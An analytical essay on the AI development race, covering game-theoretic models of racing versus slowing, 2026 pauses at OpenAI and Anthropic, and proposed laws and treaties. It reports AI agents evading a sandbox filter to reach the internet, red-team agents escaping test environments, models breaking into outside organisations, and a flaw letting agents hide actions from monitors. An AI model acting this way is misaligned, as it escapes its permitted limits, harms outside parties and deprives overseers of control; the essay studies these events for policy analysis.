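Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a treaty would probably fail even if Washington and Beijing both took safety seriously. He reasoned that governments that understand AI well enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. Hunter Ash makes a related argument by comparing superintelligence to nuclear weapons. A country can keep nuclear weapons unused and fire back if attacked, but a country that has agreed not to build superintelligence has nothing to respond with when it discovers that its rival cheated. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes both arguments and disputes Aschenbrenner's.

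Goldstein (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, also published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that China may be the greatest barrier to a slowdown. He notes that Anthropic's June essay on self-improvement never mentions China. He thinks that the American lead comes mainly from better access to computing power, that China is determined to match this access, and that China shows interest in safeguards largely to blunt the American lead. He offers little evidence for this view of China's motives, but a government can act on such a suspicion without much proof. Chinese officials could just as easily suspect American proposals for a slowdown.

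### Wanting to slow, slowing alone and slowing together

The objection is that nobody wants to slow down, that nobody will do it alone, and that no group can do it together.

Some leaders of AI companies say they are open to slowing down if their competitors do too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange as evidence that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do, though neither man gave anything up by saying so.

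A competitor that wants a joint slowdown may still refuse to slow down alone. Few people would volunteer to be the only taxpayer in their country, yet countries collect taxes. Most of the arguments above support only the claim that competitors won't slow down alone. To conclude that nobody will slow down, we would also have to show that they won't do it together.

### Models in which competition erodes safety

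*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu), and each chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its care, because care slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with a probability equal to the care it took. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

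Suppose all teams can see one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes care s, the runner-up can overtake only by taking less than s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth just under s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up holds back as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the winner's AI has only a 10% chance of being safe.

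The table solves the model for e = 1 and μ = 1.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own | Chance of disaster if every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Adding teams increases the danger whether capabilities are visible or hidden. When they are visible, more teams make it more likely that the top two are close, which leaves the leader little room to take precautions without being overtaken. When they are hidden, each team has less reason to be careful, because its own carelessness harms it only if it wins, and it wins less often when there are more teams.

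Information about where teams stand raises the danger because teams that know the race is close take almost no care, while teams without that information take a moderate amount. The difference grows with μ, the importance of capability in winning the race. At μ = 2, two teams with no information take full care, but two teams with full information run a 42% risk of disaster.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models firms that choose between speed and safety. In the model, splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her policy school, that a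 catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

In the same model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. A compute cap that took resources from every firm in such a market could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Setting a minimum for safety research, as the AI Futures Project proposes, would reduce that risk.

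*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as a series of investment decisions and reaches a similarly bleak result. It describes a "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can, even though they expect to lose by doing so. Increasing the size of the shared catastrophe doesn't by itself restrain them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies going through a takeoff. If they race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share of computing power they spend on capabilities research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. The difference comes from two incentives: each company wants to win, and each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. How much of the gap in risk comes from wanting to win depends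 on which incentive is removed first, but the average over both orders is 65%.

Most of the model's inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capabilities research. Because the model assumes that companies race, it can't show that the contest causes real companies to race. Its results on restraint are more useful. In the model, when one company adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would.

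### A game with two players

A small example shows when these incentives rule out slowing down. Two developers share a prize worth 10. If both race or both slow down, each gets 5. If only one races, the racer gets 8 and the other gets 2. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if both slow down, 15% if one races and 20% if both race. Each developer loses D in a catastrophe.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
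|---|---|---|
| You slow | 5 − 0.05D | 2 − 0.15D |
| You race | 8 − 0.15D | 5 − 0.20D |

If your rival slows, racing gains you 3 and adds 10 percentage points to the risk, so it is worth it when 0.10D is less than 3, or D is below 30. If your rival races, racing still gains you 3 but adds only 5 points to the risk, so it is worth it when D is below 60. The next table shows your payoff for three values of D.

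| D | Both slow | You race alone | You slow alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 40 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −3 | Do what the rival does |
| 80 | 1 | −4 | −10 | −11 | Slow, whatever the rival does |

Below 30, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 30 and 60, it is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by cooperating but can each catch a rabbit alone. In that range, it is stable for both sides to slow down and also stable for both to race. Above 60, each side does better by slowing down, whatever its rival does.

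The original argument began with the premise that whoever slows alone loses. At D = 80, the player who slows alone does lose the contest, getting 2 while the racer gets 8. But slowing is still the better choice, so the premise doesn't show that nobody slows.

In the middle range, each player's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to slow. If D is 35, a player should slow only if it thinks that chance is above about 71%. The threshold falls to 50% if D is 40 and to 20% if D is 50. The belief that rivals will never slow can therefore be self-fulfilling, because players who hold it won't slow either.

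Whether a company races depends heavily on what it counts as a loss. A company that thinks only of its shareholders can lose little more than its own value, which puts D well below 30, so it will race. Its executives might also count their own lives, or everyone else's, in which case D could be enormous. Beliefs about probability matter just as much, since someone who thinks the risks are a tenth as large as those above will race unless D exceeds 300.

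A very large D deters a company from racing against a rival that races only if the company's own racing adds to the danger. Suppose catastrophe were 20% likely as soon as anyone raced, however many joined in. Racing would then be the best reply to a rival that races, whatever the value of D, which is close to Dziuda's point about firms that may as well take part. But slowing would still be the best reply to a rival that slows, as long as D was above 20, so the same company could keep an agreement to stop together.

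The thresholds also depend on how the prize is divided. If a lone racer took all 10, the thresholds would rise from 30 and 60 to 50 and 100. If the players agreed beforehand to limit the winner's share to 6.5 and give the other player 3.5, the thresholds would fall to 15 and 30. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies a related idea, in which firms promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. When no clear leader has emerged, such promises can in theory guarantee full safety and still raise the firms' expected payoffs, but each firm has to trust the others to keep their promises.

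### Replies to the arms-race picture

Several writers argue that the real situation looks more like the middle of that table than the top. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* derives a threshold for when a side whose rival has paused should pause too. W is the value of building superintelligence first and keeping control of it, D is the harm from losing control, and p is the chance of losing control. If neither side builds it, nothing changes. The side should then pause when p is greater than W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, that means any p above 10%.

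The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, because you can't lose to a rival who has paused. This answers Ash only in part, since he worries about a rival who pretends to pause. A joint pause is still stable, but the worse it is to lose, the more each side must trust the other to pause. Suppose p = 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, then in the same model pausing is better once you are more than 44% sure that the other side will pause. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, you need to be more than 71% sure.

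The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, gives a similar example with two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. In that last case, the resulting world order is somewhere between the one you want and the one your rival wants. Rushing is probably your better choice if your rival will rush, but if your rival holds back, rushing raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%.

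Whether victory is worth those 40 points depends on how bad the rival's victory would be. Suppose a government values extinction at 0, a world led by its own country at 1, and a compromise at the average of its own world and its rival's. Holding back together is then the better choice if it values the rival's world at more than one-ninth. So a government has reason to break a joint slowdown only if it thinks life under its rival would be almost as bad as extinction. Some people talk about China that way, though probably fewer would hold to that view if they had to put a number on it.

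According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of a race value racing alone at 4, neither side racing at 3, both racing at 2 and slowing alone at 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. They lower both racing to 1 because of dangers such as misaligned AI, misuse, and a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. They lower racing alone to 3 because the decisive advantage may never come, and raise neither racing to 5 because of what countries could gain by cooperating. These changes turn the game into a stag hunt.

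Only the order of the numbers matters, and the first change leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. The argument depends mostly on doubts about the prize and hopes for cooperation. But it could have been stronger, because a country that races alone also faces the danger, which should lower the value of racing alone.

They argue that no country is certain to race whatever its rival does, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. In 2025 they thought an international race had not yet begun, partly because governments were investing little in frontier models, but the American government's AI Action Plan of that year already had "Winning the Race" in its title.

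### Technologies people held back

Martin describes a fatalism in the industry, the belief that if people can invent a technology, someone eventually will. That may be true, but it isn't an argument against throttling, which is meant only to delay the technology.

Grace thinks people exaggerate how hard economic forces push. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She also lists valuable technologies that people have deliberately slowed or avoided because of safety or ethics:

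- American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.
- Scientists working on recombinant DNA organised their own moratorium, followed by guidelines that ruled out some experiments.
- Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.
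- Concerns about safety have held back nuclear power and geoengineering.

She infers that restraint is common and often needs no treaty. Countries adopted similar rules on human genetics without an explicit agreement, although she thinks any one of them could have become more competitive by departing from those rules. Stigma, professional norms and local laws can spread without anyone designing a worldwide system. If people came to believe that a kind of AI would probably kill whoever built it, they would avoid building it out of self-interest, with little need to coordinate.

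These cases show that people don't always develop valuable technology as fast as they can, but most of them are poor analogies for a race. Delaying the strep vaccine hurt patients rather than the regulators, who had no rival about to overtake them. No government expected human cloning to give another country a military advantage within a year. The closest match on Grace's list is nuclear weapons. Several states built them because they feared falling behind, although non-proliferation has kept their number small. This suggests that it is easier to limit how many countries join a race than to stop the leaders.

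### Disagreement, large prizes and secrecy

Developers may disagree about the danger. Suppose one developer in the two-player game thinks D is 50 and the other thinks it is 20. The less worried developer races whatever the other does. The more worried developer knows this and races too, because it expects −5 from racing and −5.5 from slowing alone. If both thought D was 50, both could slow and receive 2.5 each.

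Carlsmith accepts that some players may be like this sceptic. They might not want even a joint slowdown, which would make the situation worse than a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Grace is more hopeful about persuasion and points to surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. But each player's decision depends on how much they think a slowdown would reduce that risk, and people who agree on the 5–10% figure can still disagree about the reduction.

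The prize may also be larger than in any of the historical cases. In the game, a prize ten times as large raises both thresholds tenfold, so a catastrophe that would once have deterred everyone no longer would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that AI may not give its first owner much power over a rival who is only slightly behind. A capable state could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. And if an intelligence explosion did produce a huge lead, the humans who started it might lose control of the AI.

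They admit that none of this is conclusive. Theft makes a lead less valuable to win, but it also helps a rival overtake a leader who slows. Their last point is the strongest, because it means that the winner is least likely to collect the prize in the scenario where the prize is largest.

Secrecy could keep competitors racing even if they agree about the danger and the prize. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance until each decides to stop for good. When the danger is high compared with the profits from going further, each wants to stop if the other does. If each can immediately see when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop as well. If each takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes.

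Trust matters in the same model, because each firm may suspect that the other is the kind that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change alone) ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may or may not avoid disaster, and faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm may wait to see the other stop when both would otherwise have stopped at once.

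*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which firms can pause and resume development. Safety research improves at a steady rate, and the risk depends on how far the leading firm has gone beyond it. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is moderate, they may race or hold each other to a safe pace, and if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. Even when restraint works, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, so its refusal to slow down doesn't prove that restraint has failed.

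Restraint is harder to sustain in this model if firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Developers already use new models internally before release, so this concern applies in practice.

In the 2016 model, by contrast, more information made disaster more likely. The teams in that model learned how strong their rivals were, but they chose only once and could not react to each other. In the 2026 models, it helps to know whether a rival has slowed down or pressed ahead. A rule requiring companies to publish everything about their latest AI models would reveal both kinds of information, so it would be safer to confirm that a company has slowed down without revealing exactly how far ahead it is.

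### Using a lead, dropping out or slowing together

A company that is far enough ahead can slow down alone and still lead, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". But it can slow down only until its lead runs out, and if companies race to build leads they can burn later, they may all end up without one.

A company can also drop out of the race, accepting that others will pass it. Carlsmith mentions several reasons it might, including a refusal to risk destroying humanity even if somebody else will do so anyway. It could still publish safety research that the remaining racers use. In one of Grace's models, putting all its effort into safety is the best choice even for a player who cares about winning. The model assumes that misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and that the rival puts everything into speed. Safety is still the best choice because half of the player's safety work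 also protects the rival's system, which requires the rival to use that work.

Slowing together can provide more time than either, and Carlsmith expects it to be easier within a country than between countries. Companies in one country share a government that can set rules for all of them, so the premise that no authority can bind everyone is false within a country. No such authority exists above governments, but states do have treaties, inspection bodies and export controls, and they could control the large amounts of specialised hardware that AI depends on.

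In the Chicago model, a firm can sometimes gain by being the first to commit to going slower and spending more on safety. If its rivals believe the commitment, they should slow too, and all of them may end up better off. The researchers add that firms may also ask for common rules, because rules that apply to everyone reduce the pressure to skimp on safety.

Even a feasible slowdown can be a bad idea. International restraint may concentrate power in whoever controls AI development, or give an advantage to authoritarian states that evade it. Badly designed limits could provoke a backlash or leave an overhang whose effects arrive before society has adjusted. Carlsmith still wants governments to develop the ability to slow AI, because more time for safety research could decide whether humanity survives. But he accepts that the harms of the available options could outweigh their benefits, even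 while serious risk remains. A government could therefore reject a particular limit even if it trusted its rivals completely.

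## What AI developers did in 2026 when slowing down was costly

Competition doesn't always stop AI developers from choosing to slow down. In 2026, some pressed on even when they thought it wiser to stop, but OpenAI twice interrupted work on its most capable models, and Anthropic put off training its next one.

It is less clear how much these cases prove. A company that stops because its software has been attacking strangers may only be responding to an accident, as a chemical plant does when it shuts down after a leak. Better evidence would be a slowdown that no accident forced, that required the company to give up something it wanted, that lasted long enough to affect a takeoff, and that outsiders could confirm. None of the cases below meets all four conditions.

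### Developers that pressed on

The strongest evidence for the objection came in February, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for which safeguards it needs before developing more capable models. The new version dropped a pledge to pause if the safeguards weren't adequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

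A pledge to pause is easy to make while dangerous models are years away. Anthropic withdrew this one as they came closer, which is roughly what the race models would predict. The revision still leaves room for a pause by a company that is well ahead, so it supports the claim that nobody will slow down if that means losing the lead. It is weaker evidence that nobody will slow down at all.

In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if its rivals did too. Tech Trenches, a programmer's newsletter, calls the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival will always refuse. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, seemed to be that rival in September, when he suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. But according to ETV Bharat, he also said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

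Anthropic also kept releasing new products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September call for slower progress. On 9 November it announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it said were better at coding, reasoning and understanding images, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. These releases are consistent with Amodei's call, because he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that pacing doesn't mean halting training and that progress would still seem fast. But customers would have had trouble noticing a slowdown.

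### Two pauses at OpenAI

Anthropic had withdrawn a pledge in February, but OpenAI kept one of its own when it slowed work on Astra, a model it was still developing. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the highest category of danger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

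On 18 August, OpenAI announced a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. It had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. OpenAI later said that it restarted the large run on 28 August. The company described itself as having "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

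OpenAI wouldn't say when the slowdown had started or when it expected to return to its usual pace, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, a Russian report that draws on the Guardian. Much of the work on Astra was still waiting for better security, and Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of safety, said things were very far from back to normal. Even so, OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, within five weeks of its first announcement.

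The September pause followed an incident on the 20th. An agent in a training run was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent found a gap in the filter that blocked internet addresses and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Beijing news site 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

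OpenAI considered this incident less serious than its earlier ones but reacted more strongly. It stopped the run and decided never to resume it, even though the training had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. It then suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it said the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI counted from 20 September, when it stopped only the one run. It paused its other work some time between then and 25 September, when it published its decision, so the full pause lasted between six and 11 days.

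OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its own test environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI says it fixed what they found before it restarted. This suggests that the pause was worthwhile and that it was partly a security repair. A company whose training systems are this insecure has reasons to stop that have little to do with the pace of AI, including the risk of lawsuits and the theft of its models.

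On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI gave up a product, not just training time, but halting a release doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model in its own research.

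### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic also had incidents over the summer. It reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations. 千龙网 reported that Anthropic responded by freezing some of its reinforcement learning environments, suspending non-essential training and moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. Anthropic itself said on 31 August that it had paused the riskier environments for several weeks.

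In an earlier case, Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model from February to June, and in April it called the model too dangerous for the public. In October, Amodei estimated that the wait had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches). If he is right, this was the largest sacrifice any developer made for restraint that year. Delaying a release is also the kind of restraint that does least to slow a takeoff, because Anthropic could keep using Mythos internally.

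On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the decision, so this is the closest thing in the record to a voluntary slowdown. He also promised to extend the delay if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

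Along with the delay, Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted the use of one model inside the company while testing continued. It also adopted the 14-day wait before new models work on their successors. Smaller research projects went on as before.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial in a race", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead if it made no progress during those six weeks. But in the simulations that Lifland reported, where other research continued, the delay to dangerous capabilities was only two or three days, about 6% of the six weeks.

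Amodei's figure and the simulated one can both be right. Customers may well wait six weeks longer for the model that Anthropic would have started in November. But dangerous capabilities can also come from better algorithms and more reinforcement learning, and work on those continued. When pretraining does start, it can use whatever the researchers have learned since November, so the company recovers some of the lost time. The delay is therefore an inefficient way to slow a takeoff, since it holds up Anthropic's model for six weeks to slow the takeoff by a few days.

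Anthropic's delay makes more sense as time for security and alignment work. Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, before there were any to steal. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving over 100 more, including some senior technical leaders. Six weeks of that work may be worth having even if the rest of the field hardly slows.

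### What the pauses cost and who could check them

The table sets out what each case cost the developer and what an outsider could confirm.

| Case | Cost to the developer | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on coming products, and a hold on its largest run | Very little, since OpenAI wouldn't say when the slowdown began |
| OpenAI, September | Six to 11 days of work on its best models, and one abandoned training run | Very little at the time |
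| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new model | Whether the public can use the model |
| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks without some training environments, and 150 engineers taken off products | Very little |
| Anthropic, Mythos | Part of a lead of several months, on Amodei's estimate | Whether the public could use the model |
| Anthropic, November to January | A later next model, and over 100 more staff moved to safety work | A statement to investors, but not the planned or actual start date |

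Withheld releases are the easiest cases for outsiders to check, but they may not slow the feedback loop inside a company at all. Pausing training slows the loop more, though almost nobody outside the company can see it happen.

After its September pause, OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought the pause was still in effect. A competitor that had stopped to match OpenAI could have lost that time.

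Outside evaluators saw more than the public did, but not everything. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. Companies' own reports can also come late. In September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

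The losses from slowing down are almost as hard to check as the dates. OpenAI gives no figure for how far its September pause set it back against competitors. The company was short of computing power that month. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so that it could serve existing ones. If chips that weren't training could serve customers instead, the pause may have cost less revenue than it seems, though delaying research would still set the company back in a close race.

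### Cheap signals or real costs

The newsletter Tech Trenches makes the critics' case most sharply. It argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. It also notes that Anthropic has repeatedly issued warnings close to product launches and financing. The company filed confidentially to sell shares about three days before its June essay on self-improvement. It listed on 19 November, in an offering that raised a record $81 billion, and Amodei published his second essay on pacing 11 days later.

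The newsletter admits it can't prove anyone chose these dates for effect, and the coincidences are weaker evidence than they look. Between 22 September and 19 November, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, published its prospectus, announced two more models and went public. An essay published on any day in that period would have come within about two and a half weeks of one of these events.

The prospectus also makes it harder to dismiss the delay as publicity. On 26 October, more than a month before Amodei's essay, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. It listed the delay among the risks of buying the shares and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A false statement in the prospectus would expose the company to legal action, which is why Tech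 Trenches itself believes that something did change.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but that doesn't show that investors saw no cost in a six-week delay, as the newsletter Tech Trenches concludes it does. Investors had been able to read about the delay before the shares started trading, so the price may already have included it. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, as the newsletter acknowledges.

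Still, a sacrifice is convincing evidence of caution only if a company that didn't care about caution would be unwilling to make it. A careless developer could postpone one training run, continue the rest of its research and announce the delay as proof of its caution. It would find it harder to move more than 100 technical staff off its products, or to withhold a finished model from paying customers for four months. The withheld releases and staff transfers are therefore better evidence of sincerity than the more widely reported delay.

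Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. But he also says that some recruits join because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a developer that slows a little may recover part of what it gives up by attracting better staff. That would make the sacrifice smaller than it looks, and it would weaken the objection, which assumes that a company only loses by slowing down.

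Political pressure also gave companies a reason to slow down. OpenAI's August announcement came a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had asked the leading AI companies to stop development. In September, members of Congress were pressing for a response to the dangers of AI, and Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. A company that slows down for that reason is still acting in its own interest, since its incentives include the threat of regulation as well as the race.

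### Asking to slow together

Many people inside the companies agree with part of the objection. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

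The signatories wanted the option of slowing down to exist, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Google DeepMind, as well as Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever commented that the effort would work only if it was international, and that a badly designed version could make things worse. Some signatories were among the few people with the power to make a company stop unilaterally, but Leo Gao, a signatory who works at OpenAI, wrote that no individual actor was willing to do so.

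Signing the letter requires a developer to give up very little, and even one that meant to keep racing would have a reason to sign. In the previous section's two-player game, each side is better off if its rival slows, whatever it does itself. The letter may still help by changing what developers expect of one another. John Schulman, chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because it helped to establish common knowledge of the possible need for coordination, meaning that people know about it and know that others do too. In the middle range of the game, where each side wants to do whatever the other does, such expectations can determine the outcome. Schulman also wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved.

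The chief executives went further on 12 September. Amodei published his first essay on pacing at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Early in the afternoon Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development. By evening Hassabis had said that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz counts nine hours from the essay to the last endorsement.

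Only some of this committed anyone to anything. Altman said in an interview released that day that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Outsiders can check that promise, and keeping it meant waiting to raise a great deal of money, though a company might have several reasons to delay a listing. Anthropic committed unilaterally to only the first of the three steps in Amodei's plan, which was to give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee. Evaluators can help confirm that a company has slowed down, but giving them access doesn't slow it down. Another step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, some of which would need government support to be legal. The remaining step was coordination with authoritarian governments.

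David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeals were a bid to capture the regulators or an election-season trick. Both companies slowed some of their work in the next eleven weeks, OpenAI after its incident and Anthropic without one. But the training pauses of 2026 lasted only days or weeks. Amodei had written that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

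The day before Amodei's essay, Siddiqui reported that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals and how hard it might be to get them to agree. Business Standard notes that by 30 November, both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for common rules, so that safety wouldn't depend on individual developers choosing to slow down.

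## Whether law or treaty could make restraint rational

If developers want rules that apply to everyone, a government can impose them within its own borders, but states would need a treaty to bind one another. A law or treaty helps only if it makes restraint the better choice for those it covers.

### What a penalty does to the race

In the two-player game described earlier, a developer that loses only 20 in a catastrophe (D = 20) does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing is worth 1 more than slowing if the rival slows, and 2 more if the rival races. If a law penalises racing, each developer will subtract the expected penalty from the value of racing. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty times the chance of being caught.

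| Expected penalty | Best reply to a rival that slows | Best reply to a rival that races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Race | Race |
| 1.5 | Slow | Race |
| 2.5 | Slow | Slow |

Even the weaker law turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which companies can safely slow down if they trust each other. The stronger law makes slowing down a company's best choice even if it trusts none of the others.

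Bigger fines cannot easily make up for poor detection. For an expected penalty of 2.5, the fine has to be 5 if the authorities catch half of all breaches, and 25 if they catch one in ten. A fine of 25 is about three times what a company can win by racing alone, and the company might be unable to pay it.

The penalty also has to come before a company wins a takeoff, because a fine two years later wouldn't undo the win. An ordinary fine wouldn't hurt much either. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts Anthropic's value when it listed at about $1.5 trillion, so a $10 billion fine would cost it less than 1% of that. Blocking a model would hurt far more, because it would deny the company the benefit of winning.

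A law can also change what a developer expects of its rival. At D = 35, a developer should slow only if it thinks its rival is more than about 71% likely to slow. If it believes there is an 80% chance that regulators would make the rival slow, it has reason to slow even if it could break the rule itself without being punished.

### What American legislation could do

Amodei's five principles for American legislation include the waiting period and the capability thresholds discussed earlier. The other three would mostly improve detection:

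- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
- Evaluators working inside each company, with roughly an employee's access, would check that its safeguards operate as it describes.

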